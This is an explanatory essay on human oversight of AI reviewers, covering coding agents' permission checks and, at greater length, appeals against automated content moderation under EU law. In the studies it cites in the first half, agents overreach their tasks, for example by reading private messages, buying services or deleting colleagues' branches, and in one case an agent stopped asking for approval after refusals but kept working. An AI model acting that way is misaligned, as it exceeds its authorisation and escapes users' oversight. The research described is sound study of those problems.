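A specific instruction is a good reason to lift a block that rests on doubt about what the user wanted. It is a weaker reason when the action affects other people. If the user says "delete every branch on the server that is more than a year old", the request is clear, but a colleague may still need one of those branches. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) makes a similar point with refunds, which an agent may issue while it is authorised to, but not after somebody withdraws that authority. The paper tests whether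 AI reviewers change their decisions when the authorisation changes but the operation stays the same.

It makes sense to let users lift blocks on their own files, and to require the owner of a shared system to agree before an agent deletes anything there. The organisation should make decisions about company secrets, because one user's mistake could expose everyone.

Anthropic's settings only partly support this division. An organisation can set central rules that developers can't remove, but a developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft denial. To set a limit that developers can't override, the organisation has to use a permission denial. The AI reviewer ignores exceptions in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded project can't grant itself permission.

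A standing exception should include its reason, as a team's instructions for code review should. One of Anthropic's example exceptions allows the agent to release software to a test environment because it is separate from the live one and resets every night.

People may be reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds set rules on spending, sending information, deletion and private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When a simulated agent later asked to do something beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199 requests. An "ask" rule therefore gives little protection if the user approves whatever the agent requests.

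### When the AI reviewer doesn't know the organisation

Many wrong flags occur because the AI reviewer lacks information about which systems belong to the organisation. By default, it treats only the agent's working folder and the servers already linked to the project as trusted. If the agent tries to save a file to the team's cloud storage, the reviewer may flag this as sending company data outside the organisation.

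An organisation can remedy wrong flags by describing its systems in ordinary language. Anthropic recommends starting with code repositories and the main internal services, which resolves the most common wrong flags. Trusting a destination lets the agent send data there but not delete anything. Whoever adds the destination should still know who can read what the agent sends.

Developers can add these descriptions for themselves, or the organisation can supply them to everyone. Central descriptions are better for shared systems, because otherwise each new employee will encounter the same wrong flags and may not know enough to contest them.

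Unless someone specifies which systems are sensitive, the AI reviewer also treats any server with "prod" in its name as part of the live service. A harmless test server with such a name could therefore trigger mistaken flags, while a live server without "prod" in its name might get less protection.

Claude Code can look up some of the missing facts itself. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes, it checks whether the project has any and gives the result to the AI reviewer. Other facts can come only from the user or the agent. For example, a deletion command may refer to a folder by a variable whose value appeared only in an earlier command's output, which the AI reviewer doesn't receive. The AI reviewer then blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent writes out its full path.

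### How well people judge an agent's actions

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language and arrives at a natural pause. But neither rate measures how well users spot danger. Users often reject a plan because they want changes, and since most commands are harmless, even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

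Other evidence suggests that many users aren't careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

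People may also shift their attention from approving actions to interrupting the agent when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users did.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while an AI reviewer blocked 89%. The testers did worse in long sessions, but the AI reviewer did not. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the AI reviewer let through, so they would have added little as a second check.

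Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on a real project. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either side stopped harmless ones. The experiment does show how badly people catch danger among routine prompts. But the testers had no flag to assess, so it doesn't show how well people judge a rare flag with an explanation.

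Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had picked out. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the manual sessions may have involved riskier work, because people choose which mode to use. One of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when working on live systems, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes.

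Another part of Yan's experiment comes closer to testing how people judge flags. A model approved eight of a simulated agent's 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user. Seven of the ten went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge, and the 44 participants approved these seven 46% of the time. Yan's figures imply that participants approved the other three, which were harmless, about 89% of the time. If each referral counts as a flag and each approval as an overturn, the correct-overturn rate is about 89%, the wrong-overturn rate is 46% and d′ is about 1.3.

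The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't explain why the model had referred it. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 84% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful even though they hadn't asked for it. Another 34 people had to decide on all 18 actions and approved 40% of the overreaching ones, so there was no sign that receiving fewer requests made people more careful.

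### Showing what the command would do

Explaining what a command would do may help users more than showing them fewer prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Even a short command can be uninformative if it runs a script whose contents the user can't see.

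*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting an action to 80 people. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. The user can see the problem only if they learn that the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

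Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe. Treating each approval as an overturned flag gives the d′ values in the table:

| Information shown | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
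| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

The rise in d′ suggests that the extra information made people better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, as well as more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from arranging them around the consequence could be due to chance. Arranging them this way also didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, perhaps because a single sentence couldn't convey the whole chain.

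For the agent that tried to delete old branches, a flag could look like this:

> **Blocked: would delete 14 branches on the shared server**
> Your request: "clean up old branches"
> Why blocked: you may have meant only the branches on your computer
> Effect: three branches contain colleagues' unfinished work
> Possible mistake: the main project already includes the work from the other 11
> Undo: only if somebody has kept a copy
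> Options: allow once | delete local branches only | stop and discuss
> Exact command and branch names | Full record

Ordinary software can find most of these facts before the command runs. The user can then correct the AI reviewer about what they meant, and the AI reviewer can alert the user to the colleagues' work.

The last option addresses a problem that Salerno and colleagues found in their interviews. After one developer refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. The same choice would help when a user confirms an AI reviewer's block, because otherwise the agent may keep looking for other ways to do something the user doesn't want.

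### Making mistakes reversible

Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when they can't. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. This is more useful than sorting by type of command, since deleting a file with a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy.

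Sometimes a designer can make the action reversible instead of asking the user to judge it in advance. In *Aegis OS* (2026), the agent works on a copy of the project and asks for approval once, before applying its changes to the original. Over 50 simulated tasks with 1,500 actions, this reduced prompts by 94%. *Aegis OS* simulated the human approvals too, so the result doesn't show whether people would check one large set of changes more carefully than many small commands.

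Working on a copy doesn't help with emails or other messages, because the sender can't make people forget what they have read. Two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed insist on approving any messages or comments to colleagues themselves. But if the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, the user can reasonably lift the flag alone, because colleagues can recover anything they still need. Without such a backup, the owners of the three unfinished branches should have to agree first.

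## What the flagged person must be told

Someone whose post disappears from a platform depends on what the platform tells them, whereas a programmer can run the code and an agent's user can read the command. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the minimum. Companies that store users' content must send a *statement of reasons* when they restrict a post, an account or a user's payments because of illegal content or a breach of the company's terms.

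### Article 17, item by item

The duty also covers *demotion*, in which a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. Elvin learned of a restriction like this only by asking why views had collapsed. Under Article 17, a platform must explain a demotion by the day it takes effect.

Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article, which requires five kinds of information. If the nurse with the naloxone kits lived in the EU, the platform could cover them badly or well:

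| Required information | Uninformative notice | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction | "We restricted your content." | "We removed your post in all countries, permanently. Your account is unaffected." |
| The facts relied on | "We investigated on our own initiative." | "Your caption includes 'I've got naloxone kits again' and 'message me and I'll drop one off'. Nobody reported the post." |
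| Use of automation | "We may use automated tools." | "An AI system found and removed the post. No person has looked at it." |
| The rule and why it applies | "Your post violates our terms." | "Rule 7.2 bans offers to sell or trade drugs. Naloxone is a medicine, and you offered to deliver it." |
| Means of redress | "You may appeal." | "Request a review in the app by 12 April 2027. You can also go to an independent dispute body or to court." |

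Where relevant, the first item includes the countries affected and how long the decision applies. Husovec (2024) argues in *Fair Moderation Process* that a platform owes an individual explanation when it targets specific posts, but only a general disclosure when it changes its recommendations to show less violence overall. A warning label usually falls outside Article 17 unless the platform also hides the post.

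The flagged person must be told whether somebody reported the post, but the platform names whoever reported it only where strictly necessary. Husovec points out that someone accused of infringing a trademark needs to know who claims to own it, because the defence may depend on the answer. But a user accused of posting a sexually explicit picture can argue that it isn't explicit without knowing who complained.

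The platform has to disclose whether automated tools found the post or took part in the decision, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works. Even this limited disclosure helps the nurse, because she learns that no person has looked at her photo.

Article 17 requires a platform's statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and to let the person use the means of redress effectively. It doesn't expressly require the platform to quote the offending words or list what the AI reviewer didn't see. But when a platform could easily quote one sentence, it is hard to see how a notice without the quotation meets that standard.

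Under Article 17, platforms don't have to send a statement if they have no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial, which mainly means spam. Separate rules apply when an authority orders a removal. Comments on code and blocked agent commands also fall outside Article 17, because they don't restrict anything a user has posted.

### What platforms actually file

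Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026).

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these statements, examined 131 million from ten days in November 2023 and found little detail in them. In the field for the facts relied on, Google Shopping used the same stock text in 99.5% of its statements, and in 98.5% of TikTok's, the company wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative. These two companies filed so many statements that their stock texts appear in about 69% of the sample.

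The field for the rule was sometimes more useful. Google Shopping's most common entry was "Promotional overlay on image", which a seller can check by looking at the image. Facebook always cited section 3.2 of its terms, which gives the user almost nothing to dispute.

Brandes looked at recent statements from 25 platforms, one from each. Eighteen didn't explain in writing why the item broke the rule, and a stricter reading raises this to 24. In the one statement that passed both readings, the platform told a developer that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use, which the developer can check immediately. Another platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is tiny and nearly all from one day, and a language model classified the statements before Brandes checked the results.

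The Commission's form may be partly responsible. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other breaches of their terms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the catch-all has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. A platform can therefore choose the vague label without being wrong. The paper also cites Kaushal's finding that 99.8% of statements rely on a platform's own terms, and treats it as the share that use the catch-all. But that figure comes from a different field, which records whether the platform relied on its terms or on the law, and a statement that relies on the terms can still name a precise rule.

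The database is also incomplete. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that X reported hundreds of thousands of actions in response to notices of illegal content but filed no matching statements. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a platform that filed no statements about automated actions, although its transparency reports showed some automation.

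The notices users receive may be less vague than the database entries. Platforms must include the means of redress in the notice, for example, but the database has no field for it. A platform could also quote a user's post in the notice and submit only stock text to the database. Researchers would need to collect notices from users to find out how often that happens.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

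Many moderation flags don't meet these conditions. Losing one comment is rarely as serious as being refused a loan, but losing an account that provides someone's income may be. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X's automatic restriction of an account that someone used for work.

Having a moderator confirm the flag may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a flag that moderators confirm almost every time might also count as an automated decision, although the Court ruled only on credit scoring.

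In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. Like other counterfactuals, such an explanation may justify a review but seldom shows that the decision was wrong. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

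These rights may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut the cost of complying with the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. It would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, though people could still contest the decision. Companies could also refuse people's requests for their personal data if the requests were made for purposes other than data protection, which could affect someone gathering evidence for an appeal. Member states' governments agreed their position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They then had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the GDPR's existing text still applied.

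### The AI Act and an American alternative

Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to override the system and remain aware of automation bias. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Both would suit moderation well, but ordinary content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include detecting forbidden behaviour in exams, so a student whom an AI system flags for cheating could have a right to an explanation under the Act that the nurse lacks.

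| Provision | Timing | Does it cover moderation flags? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Applies to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other hosting companies since February 2024 | Yes, if the platform restricts content, an account or payments |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since May 2018; changes under negotiation | Only if the decision is fully automated and has serious effects, as some account bans do |
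| GDPR, Article 15, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Ruling of February 2025; changes to access requests under negotiation | The explanation is available for decisions that Article 22 covers |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 | Not for ordinary content moderation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Originally due in August 2026 | Not for ordinary content moderation |

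United States copyright law gives users less explanation but a stronger way to respond. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that removes a post after a copyright complaint has to notify the user promptly to be protected from lawsuits over the removal, but it doesn't have to explain why the post infringes copyright. The user can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. To keep its protection, the platform then has to restore the post within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court.

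The user therefore doesn't have to persuade a moderator. But the procedure relies on a complainant who can sue, and there usually isn't one when an AI reviewer flags a post as hate speech on its own.

### What the Oversight Board found about account bans

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In June 2026, the Board published its first ruling on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the rules behind it.

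Users have to consult several pages to work out when Meta will ban them, and the pages conflict. One lists a 30-day restriction on creating content after five *strikes* (penalty points for violations), while another lists the same restriction after ten. Meta also doesn't publish all the restrictions it places on Instagram accounts before banning them. It told the Board that it stops these accounts only from broadcasting live, a feature available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Many users therefore wouldn't notice the last penalty before a permanent ban.

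The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments. Many came from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or said it had given no explanation, and some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. People with grievances are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common these problems are.

According to the Board, a ban notice should name the rule, the penalty and the ways to appeal, in a language the user understands. Platforms should also disclose the role of automation and of any government request. Users should have a downloadable record of their violations that they can still access after a ban. Platforms can easily overlook that a person locked out of an account may also lose access to the explanation.

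The Board also wants people to be able to give written reasons when they appeal, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire" that match the exceptions in the policy. It adds that repeating the same automated check on the same information is not an effective appeal.

The case was a pilot, so these are principles, not formal recommendations. On 2 December, the Oversight Board announced a second case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), about an account that Meta disabled because of its name and profile picture. The Board has not yet decided the case.

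### What people say they need

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues at TU Delft and Utrecht University interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked each person to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged their home as an illegal holiday rental.

The participants wanted to know who was responsible for the decision, and they wanted information that would help them understand it and do something about it. They also wanted to discuss it with the officials in charge and with outsiders such as legal advisers, and to get support from other people in the same position. A written notice can include a name and a contact, but not answers to follow-up questions. A city that investigates a limited number of homes can offer a conversation much more easily than a platform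 that removes millions of posts.

An appeal form alone may do little to improve how people feel about a decision. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of appealing against Facebook's automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people consider the decisions fairer, trust the system more, see it as more accountable, or feel more in control. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether the appeals would have corrected mistakes.

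The text of those appeals is more useful for designing notices. People disputed the decision itself, but also the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system. A moderator handling one appeal can't act on most of these complaints. A notice that states the rule's conditions and exceptions would help people focus on arguments that could succeed, and a separate channel could collect their objections to the rule.

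Explanations can also change what people contest. Schmude and colleagues cite the study in which explanations alone didn't lead people to question the process, but they also cite one in which counterfactual explanations did, because they exposed inconsistencies in the system. If the nurse learned that her post would have stayed up without the street name, she might reasonably challenge every removal at that clinic.

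### When reasons help people evade the rules

Detailed reasons also help people who break the rules deliberately. A drug dealer who learns that "message me and I'll drop one off" led to a removal can choose different words next time. As with test queries, someone with many accounts can compare results to work out what gets through. The AI reviewer would then miss more drug sales, and the platform might respond by flagging vaguer wording, which would catch more people like the nurse.

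A platform can reduce this risk by disclosing the rule and the evidence but not the detection method. The nurse needs to see rule 7.2 and the words that supposedly broke it, but not the AI reviewer's score, the threshold or the signals that made it examine her post. Where the GDPR applies, though, she may be entitled to know the principles behind the decision, so the platform can't assume it may keep the whole method secret.

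Quoting the evidence still shows evaders something about what triggered the flag, but a dealer already learns from the removal that the post failed, and can easily guess the suspicious words in a short caption. The quotation reveals most in a long post or video, where an honest user also needs it most. For ordinary posts, the benefit to people contesting wrong flags seems worth the small advantage to evaders.

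The case for secrecy is stronger when disclosing the evidence would reveal the detection method. Suppose a platform bans 40 accounts because they all post from one device within seconds of each other. Telling the owners this would show them what to change to avoid detection. The platform could instead tell them that it suspects a coordinated network, cite the rule and explain how to appeal.

The DSA's spam exception allows even less disclosure, but it is narrow. Husovec notes that it usually doesn't cover automated war propaganda, because the content isn't commercial. A platform must still give a statement of reasons for organised abuse of that kind, but the statement need only be as specific as "reasonably possible", which leaves some room to withhold detail.

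Withholding reasons from suspected spammers also harms people the platform wrongly suspects. If it flags 100,000 posts a day as spam and 98% of the flags are right, 2,000 harmless posts disappear each day without explanation. The exception doesn't apply to those posts, because they aren't spam, but the platform doesn't know which ones they are. It should therefore send even suspected spammers a short notice with the rule they allegedly broke and a way to appeal.

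The human reviewer handling the appeal should see the evidence the platform withheld from the user. A shop owner banned as part of a supposed network could then explain that several employees post from the same computer, and the reviewer could check this against the device records. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets, having a court or regulator examine what the affected person might not be allowed to see.

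## How appeals are decided

The nurse has until 12 April 2027 to appeal the platform's removal of her post about naloxone. She files the appeal with any information the AI reviewer didn't have. The platform then reviews the flag, an outside body may review it again, and if she wins, the platform restores the post. At any stage, the appeal can fail because the person deciding it lacks the evidence, time or authority to correct the mistake.

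### Filing an appeal and adding context

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Filing a complaint should be easy, because at that stage the platform only needs to know who is complaining and about which decision.

Many people who commented on the Oversight Board's first account-ban case said they couldn't appeal at all. Michael McConnell, a Board member, wrote that users often find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

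*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells press reports about Jasmine Ault, whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta shut down in September 2026. Within minutes of appealing, Ault received a message saying that the case was closed and she could not appeal again. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, but got a chatbot that closed her ticket. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake, and Ault had no way to show that it was.

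Even when people can file an appeal, they may not be able to explain their case. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal processes didn't appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law, and it can reply or change its process before the Commission makes a final decision. According to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the findings were still preliminary in January 2026, and the maximum fine is 6% of global revenue.

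A text box could change the outcome of the nurse's appeal because she could explain that the clinic gives the kits away and point to the poster in the photo as evidence. If she can only press a button, the moderator may look again at the caption that misled the AI reviewer and reach the same conclusion.

Sometimes the missing context concerns the account rather than the post. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the flag on it was right, and reviewing it again would only confirm the ban. The useful evidence is the platform's login record. An appeal form should therefore let people say that someone else was using the account, and the person deciding the appeal should then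 be shown the login record.

### Review inside the platform

Under Article 20, a platform must handle complaints promptly and without arbitrariness, reverse its decision when a complaint gives sufficient grounds, and explain the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

The Act doesn't specify how much work the person has to do. A moderator who approves an AI's draft rejection every ten seconds arguably takes part in each decision without really reviewing it. The moderator needs to see information that could change the result and have time to consider it. In the nurse's case, that means the photo, her statement and the full wording of rule 7.2.

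An appeal against an account ban requires more material. According to the Oversight Board, when users report an account, Meta reviews its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. Strikes last for a year, so a ban may depend on a post from ten months ago. If the person deciding the appeal sees only recent posts and a count of strikes, a mistaken strike for that post will still count against the user.

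The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals since the Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The 30% covers only decisions that somebody appealed, so it isn't an error rate. The figures also don't show how many appeals a person reviewed with new evidence, or how many reversals came too late to matter.

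### Review by an outside body

If the platform rejects the appeal, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision, and the user can still go to court.

The Oversight Board doesn't fill this role for banned users, because its charter doesn't let them appeal to it. Both of its account-ban cases were referrals from Meta. In the second, a human reviewer made the original decision after two users reported the account, and the account's owner never appealed.

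Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the certified bodies. It started with a one-off grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, while users pay nothing.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, the centre first checks that a dispute is within its scope, then asks the platform for the content. For a suspended account, this is the last item that led to the suspension. The centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, which they interpret with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may make a *default decision*, which favours the user even though no one has judged the content.

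From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them within its scope. When it could see the content, it overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions (59%) and upheld 1,193. It made another 7,378 decisions, 72% of its total, by default because the platform hadn't sent the content.

The 59% says little about wrong flags, because most of the content the centre saw was content that platforms had left up after somebody complained:

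| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The last figure is estimated by subtracting the other defaults from the total. For removals and suspensions together, the centre disagreed with the platform in just under half of the cases where it saw the content.

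The results also differ by rule. Under the rules on restricted goods and services, which cover posts like the nurse's, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave content up. Under the hate speech rules, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. These users chose to pursue their disputes, so the figures may not reflect ordinary decisions. Still, they suggest that platforms remove too much under the restricted goods rules and make many mistakes in both directions under the hate speech rules.

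The centre doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so someone in Rodney's position would have to find another body or go to court.

### Keeping the evidence and handing it over

More than 5,000 of the disputes within the centre's scope concerned suspended accounts, but the centre could judge fewer than 150 of them on the content. More than 4,600 of these disputes involved Meta's platforms, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them.

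Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the content, even when the user has given all the details the platforms agreed would identify it. In other cases, they send only the text of the user's profile, which is of little use. Some platforms argue that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, but Appeals Centre Europe says it does.

A default decision doesn't clear the user or oblige the platform to lift the ban, even though it may look like a victory. The centre gets messages every week from frustrated people who won by default. A platform that withholds the content also avoids having an outsider examine the flag, so it has little reason to improve its record-keeping.

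Nobody can independently review a flag unless the operator keeps the evidence and hands it over. The simplest way to ensure this is to save a sealed copy of the evidence when the AI reviewer raises the flag. For the nurse's post, the copy would contain the caption and photo, the version of rule 7.2, and the model's exact input and output, stored under record identifier F-20418. The platform would then add the nurse's statement and the reasons for its decision on her appeal.

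An outside reviewer often needs to see more than the last post to judge an account ban. The reviewer may correctly find that the last post broke a rule without learning that three of the earlier strikes were mistakes. The reviewer's copy should include every item that counted towards the ban. If the ban rests on behaviour, such as 40 accounts posting from one device, the copy should also include the records of that behaviour, even if the platform withheld them from the user.

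The platform also has to keep the copy long enough to cover a dispute, and nine months is a sensible minimum. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about decisions from the previous six months and takes up to three months to resolve them, so a platform that deletes the copy after six months could do so while a dispute is still open.

Deleting a banned account can have the same effect. Constantin describes how Meta flagged the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta replied that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't request another review. If "all" includes the records behind the flag, an outside body would have nothing to examine. A platform can hide an account immediately and still keep the evidence until the time for appeals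 runs out.

Regulators could also discourage platforms from withholding evidence by requiring them to restore any item for which they can't produce it, much as platforms restore posts under American copyright law when the complainant doesn't sue. Because a filing error could bring back a scammer or somebody who threatens journalists, the rule could apply only to ordinary posts and accounts. In dangerous cases, the platform would have a short extra period to show the evidence to a regulator.

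### Restoration

Winning an appeal is of little use if the platform restores the post too late. The nurse's post invites people to a clinic on Thursday, but Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of 65 days to decide. A Czech photographer went to the centre in December 2025 over the removal of a nude photo, in which the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The photo was back up in March 2026.

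*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes a much shorter suspension that still did damage. Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action on 17 October. The account then became visible again, but its administrators couldn't get into it for several more hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an automated tool reading profiles and posts.

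Platforms can review decisions faster when they have to. During Brazil's presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta couldn't offer that to everyone, but platforms could ask on the appeal form whether the post concerns a particular date and move urgent cases up the queue. Some people would exaggerate the urgency, so the moderator should be able to check the date against the post.

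Restoration can also be incomplete. The platform may put the post back but leave the strike on the account, or keep showing the user's other posts to fewer people. It may also flag the same person again. Constantin mentions an influencer whom Meta reinstated, banned again days later over copyright, and then reinstated again. The AI reviewer's software should check for an earlier reversal before it removes the same item under the same rule.

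When many wrong flags share a known cause, the platform shouldn't wait for people to appeal. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says that false positives more than doubled for a brief period in late 2025 and blames a bug. A platform that can identify the flags from such a period can recheck all of them, including those on people who never noticed or had given up.

Outside bodies that decide appeals often don't know whether platforms carry out their decisions. Three civil society groups challenged platforms for leaving up posts reported as hate speech, and Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 1,000 decisions on their cases. It knows of only a handful that platforms have followed. TikTok did report following a decision about a suspended user in Romania, whose post the centre found not to be hateful. The centre is asking platforms to report what they do after every decision, which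 would take little effort and would let users know whether a decision in their favour had been carried out.

### Meta's automated appeals

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for customer support and content enforcement. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that the company aimed to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. "Review requests" may cover users' reports as well as appeals, so the share of appeals that AI decides isn't clear.

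Many users believe no person looked at their case. Public comments to the Oversight Board made this complaint even about appeals over long-standing accounts with many followers. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times took up the case.

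Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), by contrast, says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. That could be true even if software closes some appeals before they reach a final decision. Ault's case closed within minutes, which left little time for a person to examine two decades of posts. Hanson waited a week, so a person may have been involved, although Constantin calls the appeal automated. Meta could settle the question by stating in each rejection whether a person reviewed the case and what material they saw.

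Meta has replied to the complaints that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It gave these figures to the Financial Times for its report on the June position, to the New York Times in July and to the Guardian in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the Guardian statement, which is the fullest version. In it, Meta says that the figures come from its latest tests and that the 13% is an average for mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content".

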